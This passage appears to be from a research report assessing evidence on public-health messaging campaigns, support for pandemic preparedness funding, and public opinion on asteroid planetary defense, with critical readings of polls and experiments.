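The statistical evidence is also weak. The p-value is 0.097 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a gain as evidence of an effect. On the usual two-tailed test, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 19% of the time even if the video did nothing. After the campaign, the researchers also added a control that was not in their registered plan, to account for vaccinations growing faster in large counties. They disclosed this and also reported the planned analysis.

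Larsen and colleagues defend the one-tailed test by arguing that they had no reason to think their advertisement could reduce vaccinations, but other research suggests a reason. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments with health authorities in which partisan endorsers often lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated and Trump's endorsement polarized responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects and rarely polarized people.

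Trump did better in two tests on unvaccinated people. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed some of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of him endorsing the vaccine. Those who saw it were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, with a sample from April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives.

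In the field experiment, the estimated gain was 260 vaccinations per county in counties where Trump had won less than 70% of the vote, compared with 103 per county overall. The video may have done less in his strongest counties because the holdouts there had firmer views on vaccination than Trump himself.

The advertisement was so cheap that a much smaller effect would still have been worthwhile. If it had led only 0.1% of viewers to get vaccinated, that would have been about 6,000 people, at a cost of $16 each.

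### Asking voters for $30 billion

After 2020, advocates also wanted public money to prevent the next pandemic. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $30 billion on preparedness, and Democrats planned to put it in a much larger package of social and climate spending. They intended to pass the package through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve a budget bill by a simple majority.

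The group Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied for the money and tested public support for it with the progressive polling firm Data for Progress. Gabriel Bankman-Fried, who led the group, wrote up the results with Ethan Winter. Gabriel's brother Sam, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, helped fund the group. The people who ran the tests therefore had a direct interest in finding high support.

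In a July survey for Bankman-Fried and Winter's *Voters Support Investing in Pandemic Preparedness*, voters backed the investment, but Bankman-Fried and Winter warned that Democrats might strike it from the package. A second survey of likely voters, from late July into early August, presented the $30 billion plan with partisan framing and with arguments for and against. *Support For Investing in Pandemic Preparedness is Resilient to Partisan Arguments*, also by Bankman-Fried and Winter, reports that support matched the July result and stayed high despite the arguments.

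This is a more realistic test than asking about the plan alone, because real proposals have opponents. But reading an opposing argument once in a survey sways people much less than hearing it for months from politicians they trust. The Delta variant was also spreading that summer, and the memo describes voters as worried about it, so they may have been thinking of the current pandemic rather than a future one.

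Congress did not pass the $30 billion plan. In November 2021, the House approved a version of the spending package with less money for preparedness, but the Senate did not pass it. The Inflation Reduction Act, the smaller law that Democrats passed instead in August 2022, did not include the plan. In early 2023, two advocacy organizations were still complaining that Congress had not acted on recent proposals to increase preparedness funding.

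### Why high support did not produce the money

PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network had commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,000 Americans, which they published as *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023). In the poll, 66% supported federal spending on preparedness, but only 50% supported an increase in line with what the Biden administration had requested. This suggests that some people may support preparedness in principle but hesitate at the cost.

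The organizations also reported that Americans would voluntarily contribute "as much as $83.5 billion per year". They got this by multiplying the average answer, $580, by 144 million taxpayers. But the median answer was $25, and about 36% of respondents said they would pay nothing. The single highest answer, $240,000, adds roughly $130 to the average of about 1,800 usable answers and $19 billion to the national total.

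Party mattered more in this poll than the 2021 memo might suggest. After the pollsters accounted for education, income and experiences of COVID-19, the odds of supporting federal funding were more than five times as high among Democrats as among Republicans. Support could still survive partisan arguments, because people can start with very different views and keep them. But the gap means that Republican legislators had less reason to fear their own voters if they opposed the money.

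In the same poll, 69% thought the government had been unprepared for COVID-19, but 49% believed the country was now better prepared than before. People who think the problem is already being solved can favor more funding without seeing it as urgent.

Another explanation is that voters are short-sighted and prefer to pay for disaster response rather than preparation, even though preparation is more cost-effective. Politicians who want to win elections then have little reason to prepare. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, almost nine in ten six-year Senate terms will pass without one. A senator who votes for preparedness funding will usually have no visible benefit to show voters, while the cost appears in the budget immediately.

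Support for emergency measures seems to fit the theory. In a 2024 poll of 1,017 adults by Harvard researchers and the de Beaumont Foundation, 71% said they would probably support mask requirements in a future pandemic like COVID-19, and 68% said the same of temporary school closures. Both figures are well above the 50% who backed higher preparedness spending a year earlier, but the questions are too different to compare directly. People may also find it easier to agree to a sacrifice that is still hypothetical.

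Weller and Jamieson (2023), in *Correcting Myopia*, considered whether voters are short-sighted or just don't know that preparation works. In two online survey experiments with more than 3,400 people, they told some participants how effective preparedness is. This information increased support for preparedness policies, even among people who had thought public health programs were ineffective. If voters did not care about the future, it should have made no difference.

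Reminding people of the harm a pandemic does may also help. People who live through a disaster often become more supportive of policies that address its causes. *Priming COVID-19's consequences can increase support for investments in public health* (Singh, 2023) found that messages about the harm done by COVID-19 can have a similar effect. These reminders may become less effective as the pandemic recedes into the past and more voters are too young to remember it.

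Both results come from message tests that measured survey support, which advocates already had. Weller and Jamieson suggest that more supportive voters could give politicians an electoral reason to fund preparedness. This would require voters to remember the issue at the next election and let it influence their choice, which a survey experiment can't show.

Congress's handling of the plan probably mattered more than any weakness in public support. The funding was already at risk in July 2021, when the advocates' own surveys found that voters liked it. It was a small part of a package on which Senate Democrats could not lose a single vote, so party leaders had to shrink the package to satisfy a few holdouts. Families who stood to gain from child care or health insurance subsidies knew it and could complain about cuts, while the people whom preparedness funding would save did not know they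 would need it. Planetary defense has a similar problem, with high public support and little spending.

None of this research tested a campaign for preparedness funding in the field. The polls and experiments measured what people said when asked, not whether voters were more likely to contact Congress, or their representatives voted differently, in places where advertising ran. It is therefore unknown whether a bigger or better campaign in 2021 would have saved any of the $30 billion.

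### When it pays to test messages first

Pretesting means comparing draft messages in a survey experiment before buying advertising for the best one. It costs money that could have bought more advertising, so it is worthwhile only if the better message makes up for the smaller audience. *Using survey experiment pre-testing to support future pandemic response* (2024) analyzed this trade-off with simulations and a review of the evidence. It found that pretesting could plausibly increase a campaign's expected impact, but that the benefit depends heavily on several quantities. The case for pretesting is strongest for campaigns with large budgets.

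A simple model shows why. If T is the cost of the test, B is the total budget and g is the proportional gain from using the message that wins the test, then pretesting pays when

(1 − T/B) × (1 + g) > 1

The gain g depends on how much the messages differ and how accurately the test measures those differences. Suppose a campaign has five drafts that raise support by an average of 2 points among people who see them, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in their true effects. With a perfect test, the campaign would choose a message that raises support by about 2.6 points, a gain of 29%. Real tests produce smaller gains because sampling error often makes a weaker message score highest. The expected gain is about 9% with 1,000 people per message and about 17% with 5,000.

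At $3 per participant, the smaller test costs $15,000 and the larger one $75,000. The table gives the change in the campaign's total impact compared with choosing a draft at random and spending everything on advertising.

| Campaign budget | 1,000 people per message | 5,000 people per message |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | −8% | −71% |
| $1 million | +7% | +8% |
| $10 million | +9% | +16% |

A test costs the same for a campaign of any size, but a better message is worth more when more people see it. In this example, even the smaller test pays for itself only if the budget is above about $186,000.

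These estimates also depend on a message's advantage in the survey carrying over fully to real advertising. If only half of that advantage carries over, the $1 million campaign gains about 3% from the smaller test and almost nothing from the larger one, while the $10 million campaign still gains 8% from the larger test. If the drafts are all equally persuasive, money spent choosing between them is wasted.

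The average campaign in Athey and colleagues' data cost about $105,000, and the Trump campaign cost slightly less. On these assumptions, neither could have afforded its own test. But the 174 health organizations spent $39.4 million in total, so a shared test of a few messages would have cost each very little. *Using survey experiment pre-testing to support future pandemic response* also concludes that health campaigns should share resources and findings. Sharing would work best for messages that suit many countries, such as where to get a vaccine and whether it is safe, and less well for an endorsement by a politician known to voters in only one country.

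## Asteroids in the news and public support for planetary defense

In early 2025, astronomers reported that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. Advocates of pandemic funding had no such date to give Congress for the next pandemic. News outlets around the world followed the odds of an asteroid impact as they rose from 1% to 3% and then fell to almost nothing.

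A telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it passed Earth. It is about 60 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to endanger humanity. A rock about 20 meters wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. Howells (2025), in *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, explained that 2024 YR4 drew attention because it was the only one of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of impact.

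### Why the odds rose before they collapsed

The table gives NASA's estimates from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), the agency's own review of the episode.

| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% |
| January 28 | 1.2% |
| About February 6 | 1.9% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 20 | Under 1% |
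| February 24 | 0.004% |

During those eight weeks, astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid would be in 2032, but its path did not change. Suppose they know only that it will cross a line 1.3 million kilometers long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 kilometers wide and sits somewhere on the line, so the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations then shorten the line to 430,000 kilometers. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next observations leave Earth off the line, the chance drops straight to zero.

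The rise was still informative, because the odds for an asteroid that is going to hit Earth also go from 1% to 3%, and then keep climbing. The odds also don't always rise before they fall. Of 100 asteroids that each have a 1% chance of impact, one should hit. If the estimates are sound, one in 33 of those that reach 3% should hit, so only about 33 of the 100 can reach 3%. The odds for the other 67 fall before then, with less publicity.

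Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* reported that 2024 YR4 officially became the most dangerous space rock known when NASA put its chance of hitting Earth at 3.1%. The European Space Agency (ESA) put the chance at 2.8% that day, and a group in Italy put it at 2.3%. The asteroid Apophis had reached 2.7% in 2004, so by the Italian estimate 2024 YR4 never set a record. Apophis is also more than five times as wide and would do far more damage.

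Astronomers rate near-Earth asteroids on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the energy it would release. Level 0 means no real danger, and level 1 is a routine discovery that needs more observation. Levels 2 to 4 deserve astronomers' attention, levels 5 to 7 are serious threats, and levels 8 to 10 are certain collisions. In late January 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Only two asteroids have reached level 3 or higher in the past 25 years. The scale helps specialists compare objects, but a newspaper reader could easily mistake "3 out of 10" for a 30% chance of impact.

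### NASA's review of the coverage

Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship in NASA's planetary defense office, interviewed 36 specialists and went through about 900 emails. In his review, he called the episode "generally a public relations success" because NASA and ESA released information openly and accurately. He also found that most news reports stated the small chance of impact correctly and were not sensationalist.

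The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The review examined 70 major articles and found that they gave substantial credit to NASA, ESA and the laboratories involved, but it didn't count how many explained why the odds kept changing or how many exaggerated the danger. Its sample includes a Tech Times article about a "world breaker" and a video titled "Is Asteroid 2024 YR4 going to kill us all?" Even Scientific American's "near-miss" could suggest that the chance of an impact had been much higher than 3%.

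Borzych describes several things that went wrong. An amateur posted a map of where the asteroid might land, which was fairly accurate at the time. A newspaper then redrew it so that the danger zone crossed several countries the original had left out, and smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had told some other organizations that it was too early to publish such maps, because the estimates would have large errors and the odds of impact would probably soon fall. The concern was reasonable, but it left readers who wanted a map to get one from somebody else.

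ESA also published information earlier than NASA, whose statements needed approval from senior managers. A few outlets concluded that NASA was not engaged. Staff suggested approving a page of basic facts in advance, with the current odds, the asteroid's size and the date of its close approach. Some organizations felt they got too little credit for early work because the agencies wanted a single account. Journalists kept asking why the odds changed, which suggests that the first announcements had not explained this well enough.

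All of this concerns what the agencies and journalists published. The review contains no survey of the public, and nobody seems to have published one on what people believed about 2024 YR4, how much it worried them or whether they trusted astronomers less afterwards. The closest is YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of Americans six months later that listed an asteroid among possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first, at 55%. But a 60-meter asteroid can't cause extinction, so the poll was a poor test of how people reacted to 2024 YR4.

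A useful survey would have asked the same people for the odds of impact in late January, at the peak and in March. Some may have remembered the 3% and missed the all-clear. Others might have decided that astronomers raise false alarms. This will matter more as new telescopes find more asteroids. The specialists Borzych interviewed expected anything from several extra level 1 cases a year to one a month. About 99 of every 100 objects that reach a 1% chance of impact will miss, so the public will hear many warnings about harmless asteroids even if every estimate is correct.

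### The scare of 1998

In March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the world's clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. He could not entirely rule out a collision. The asteroid was more than a kilometer wide, so an impact would have been a global disaster, and the story made front pages. Within about a day, astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated that the chance of a collision was essentially zero. Others found photographs from 1990 that showed it would miss by nearly a million kilometers.

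Of the two episodes that people describe as false alarms, only the one in 1998 involved a mistake. Marsden already had enough observations to rule out a collision in 2028, and no second team had checked the calculation before the announcement. In 2025, three groups calculated the odds independently and compared results, and their estimate of 3.1% was fair given the evidence they had. The 1998 alarm embarrassed astronomers, who adopted the Torino scale in 1999 and later set up formal rules for issuing warnings.

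The newer system gives the public better numbers but also keeps the story in the news longer. The 1998 scare ended almost immediately, while 2024 YR4 stayed in the news for about four weeks, and most updates during that time raised the estimated probability of impact. An inexpensive survey experiment could test whether readers can tell a corrected error from a small chance of impact that was later ruled out.

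### Did DART change public opinion?

In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small, harmless asteroid, and changed its orbit. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, was the first test of a method for deflecting an asteroid, and it got heavy news coverage. The Pew Research Center asked Americans about NASA's priorities in 2018 and again in 2023. The table shows the share who called each goal a top priority (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023, *Americans’ Views of Space*).

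| Goal for NASA | 2018 | 2023 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor asteroids that could hit Earth | 62% | 60% | −2 |
| Monitor Earth's climate | 63% | 50% | −13 |
| Basic research on space | 47% | 40% | −7 |
| Technologies with other uses | 41% | 35% | −6 |
| Effects of space travel on health | 38% | 29% | −9 |
| Search for useful raw materials | 34% | 29% | −5 |
| Search for life and habitable planets | 31% | 16% | −15 |
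| Send astronauts to the moon | 13% | 12% | −1 |
| Send astronauts to Mars | 18% | 11% | −7 |

Monitoring asteroids came first in the Pew poll because support for monitoring the climate fell by 13 points. Support for monitoring asteroids did not rise, although SpacePolicyOnline's *Pew Poll* (2023) suggested that DART might partly explain the ranking.

A better argument for an effect is that support for asteroid monitoring fell about 6 points less than support for the other eight goals, which fell by an average of 8 points. DART may have kept it from falling as much by reminding people of the danger. But the other goals are a poor comparison group, since each had its own news during those five years. Support for sending astronauts to the moon also barely changed, though it had little room to fall. Asteroid monitoring may also be less political. Democrats and Republicans were 7 points apart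 on it, at 64% and 57%, compared with about 40 points on monitoring the climate.

DART also reached fewer people than one might expect from its coverage. Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed 2,971 people in the United States and Britain five months after the collision, and only 28% had heard of the mission. After adjustment for their other views, those who had heard of it supported spending on planetary defense more, by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if knowing about DART caused that whole difference, it would have raised average support across the sample by only 0.04 points. In Pew's 2023 survey, a third of Americans had heard nothing about NASA in the past year, nearly the same share as in 2018.

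In an April 2026 experiment, YouGov showed a randomly chosen half of its respondents three photographs from Artemis II, a crewed flight around the moon. Most people liked or loved all three, but seeing them made little difference to support for spending. Of those who saw them, 48% called space missions a good use of taxpayers' money, compared with 47% of those who did not. Photographs are a weak treatment, though, and DART, which had a more practical purpose, could have had a larger effect.

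No poll since 2023 seems to have repeated Pew's question, so any effect of 2024 YR4 on policy support is unknown. An April poll by Ipsos (2026) asked about five NASA goals but left out asteroids. In that poll, 90% of people called monitoring the climate, weather and natural disasters important, and the same share said so of developing new technologies, which tied the two goals for first. That 90% can't be compared with Pew's 50%, because Ipsos combined the climate with natural disasters and counted "somewhat important" as important.

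### What a high priority means

Pew's respondents could call any number of goals a top priority and weren't told what each would cost, so they didn't have to weigh planetary defense against other goals or its cost. Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* cites a 2003 poll in which support for a new moon program was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". Mentioning the cost might reduce support for planetary defense less, since it cost $138 million in 2023, or about 41 cents per American.

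The ranking also depends on what else is on the list. Asteroids rank first in lists of jobs for NASA but much lower in lists of dangers. In a 2022 YouGov poll, 57% of people in Britain wanted the government to have contingency plans for an asteroid strike, compared with 84% for pandemics, 81% for climate change, 79% for nuclear war and 72% for the extinction of bees. Melamed and colleagues cite an American study in which people judged an asteroid impact the second least likely of 100 risks.

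In their own survey, about 53% of respondents wanted to keep spending on planetary defense at its present level, 35% wanted an increase and 12% wanted a cut. Probably few of them knew what the present level was, but their answers suggest that much of the support in Pew's polls is approval of what NASA already does rather than a demand for more.

### Asteroid Day and the B612 Foundation's claim

The B612 Foundation, an American nonprofit that campaigns for better asteroid detection, led the development of Asteroid Day. This annual event began with a declaration calling for astronomers to increase their discoveries of near-Earth asteroids a hundredfold, to 100,000 a year, within a decade. After the 2018 Pew poll, the foundation's president wrote that its efforts over the past decade had played "a major part in the new public perception" (Remy (2018), in *Pew Poll Shows Public Believes Asteroid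 Monitoring Should Be a Top Priority*).

The claim depends on the perception being new. Remy cites no earlier poll, so the figure could have been 62% or higher before Asteroid Day existed. There is also no comparison group. Monitoring the climate scored 63% in the same poll without B612's help. The Chelyabinsk explosion, which millions of people watched on video in 2013, is at least as plausible a cause of any increase as Asteroid Day.

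Hollywood films may also have raised support for planetary defense. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course for Earth, reached far more people than Asteroid Day events. Melamed and colleagues asked people how many of eight asteroid films and television programs they had seen. Those who had seen more were slightly more supportive of planetary defense, with a correlation of 0.17. Differences in viewing therefore account for about 3% of the variation in support, and even this link may exist only because people interested in space watch more films about it.

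B612's influence on specialists is better supported than its supposed influence on public opinion. In January 2025, while the asteroid 2024 YR4 was still little known, B612 member Rusty Schweickart alerted the astronomer Andy Rivkin to it. Rivkin then contacted NASA about observing it with the James Webb Space Telescope, which later narrowed the estimate of its size from 40–90 meters to about 60. This effect is small and specific, but Borzych's interviews document each step, which nobody has done for public opinion.

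### Exaggerated danger and support for spending

Melamed and colleagues also asked people to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact in their lifetime. The researchers counted "less than 1%" as the accurate answer, and more than half chose a higher one. People who gave higher estimates were more likely to want more spending.

Some respondents who gave higher estimates may not have been exaggerating. An estimate below 1% is right for asteroids wider than 140 meters but wrong for smaller ones. Every adult in the survey was alive when the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded, and a respondent thinking of that kind of event could reasonably choose a higher figure.

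The link was also weak, with each step up the scale of danger estimates associated with only 0.08 points more support on the five-point scale. The study did not randomly assign people to believe in a greater danger, so the cause could run the other way, with people who favor planetary defense giving higher estimates to justify it. Men gave lower estimates of the danger than women but were more supportive of spending, so something other than fear must also matter. General enthusiasm for space predicted support much better than estimates of the danger did.

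Telling people the true odds might lose a campaign some support, but on these figures the loss would be small even if the link were causal. Convincing someone that a danger of under 1% was closer to 25% would raise support by about 0.15 points. The survey also included a randomized test of arguments. People who read that planetary defense would help the commercial space industry were 0.08 to 0.14 points more supportive than a control group, depending on the statistical adjustments, though the lower estimate could be due to chance. An honest argument about economic benefits may therefore gain nearly as much support as a large exaggeration.

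Exaggerating the threat would also be risky. Respondents trusted scientists far more than politicians or companies for information on asteroids, and a campaign that presented every 1% chance of impact as a coming disaster would be wrong about 99 times in 100. A campaign could instead say that the chance is small, that a single impact could destroy a city and that looking for asteroids costs each American less than a dollar a year. No one seems to have tested that message against a frightening one.

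Other arguments did no better. A text about national prestige lowered support by 0.11 points in the simplest comparison, mainly because very conservative Americans reacted against it. The effect was no longer distinguishable from zero after adjustment for respondents' views on space.

The design of a mission mattered more than any of these arguments. In another randomized part of the survey, people rated imaginary deflection missions on a five-point scale. Missions that involved several countries, used a spacecraft like DART's and launched early were the most popular, scoring 4.0. Having one country act alone lowered the score by 0.56 points, launching late by 0.59 and using a nuclear explosive by 0.65. By these estimates, a nuclear mission with the other two popular features would still score about 3.3, above the neutral point of 3, while any two unpopular features together would push the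 score below it. This seems to contradict the researchers' conclusion that a mission needs all three popular features to keep more supporters than opponents. Support for planetary defense in general therefore doesn't guarantee support for the method that experts might need in an emergency.

### A shift within one survey

At the start of the survey, respondents gave planetary defense an average of about 10.5% of an imaginary budget for disasters. By the end, they gave it about 3% more (probably 3 percentage points). Melamed and colleagues take this as strong support for public outreach.

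The comparison between the two budgets is weak evidence for that. Everybody answered questions about asteroids between the two budgets, so no group spent the same time on another danger, such as earthquakes. Thinking about any danger for ten minutes may make it seem more deserving of money. Respondents could also tell what the survey was about, and some may have changed their answer because they were asked twice and thought a change was expected. The researchers describe the comparison as "acausal", meaning that it can't establish a cause.

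The shift might not have lasted either. Nobody surveyed these people again, and in the climate experiments that included a later survey, much of the effect usually disappeared within weeks. The starting figure of 10.5% is doubtful too, because people who divide a budget among a short list of dangers tend to give something to each.

Most of the additional money for planetary defense came out of the budget for infectious diseases. The researchers suggest that people may have thought the pandemic was over by 2023. If a real campaign had the same effect, it would raise support for protection against one rare disaster and lower support for protection against a far more likely one. The campaign would look like a success in a survey with questions only about asteroids, because the results wouldn't show the lower support.

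### What moved the budgets

NASA's spending on planetary defense grew from less than $10 million a year to well over $100 million in about 15 years, according to Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi*. Melamed and colleagues cite an increase of more than 4,000% in the decade to 2019. Most of this growth therefore came before or around Pew's first poll on the subject, so nobody can check whether public support rose before spending did.

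NASA's spending does not closely match the public's priorities. In 2023, 60% of Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority and 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the moon. Cosmic Log's *Cosmic threats lead the list of public’s space concerns* (2023) reports that the moon program had more than $5.4 billion that year, about 39 times as much as planetary defense. The Conversation argues that national prestige, security, science and economic interests have shaped American space policy alongside public opinion.

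Congress's role is easier to trace. In 1998 it required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide, which took 12 years. In 2005 it set the same target for asteroids large enough to destroy a city, and NASA is still working toward it. For 2023, NASA needed $170 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding such asteroids, but asked for only $40 million because other missions were over budget. Congress provided $90 million for the telescope, and the extra $50 million equals more than a third of that year's planetary defense budget. Republicans on the House science committee also complained to NASA's administrator that the agency was neglecting the 2005 target.

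The first of these requirements came in 1998, the same year as the 1997 XF11 scare and the two films, and the publicity may have helped bring it about. But scientists had been pressing for a systematic search well before the scare. Congress had asked NASA to study the problem in the early 1990s, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, which showed that large impacts still happen. The publicity probably made it easier for legislators to agree to something experts already wanted.

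Public opinion could still matter indirectly. Popular Science suggests that voters' enthusiasm may be one reason both parties support planetary defense. A legislator who votes for it annoys almost nobody, and the cost is tiny by federal standards. The pandemic plan that Congress dropped would have cost more than 200 times as much as a year of planetary defense. On this account, public support makes planetary defense politically easier to fund, while experts and a few committed legislators decide how much NASA spends on it.

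However, support at that level doesn't prevent budget cuts. Futurism reports that the planetary defense budget was once as high as $166 million a year. By 2023 it had fallen by 17%, although almost as many Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority as in 2018.
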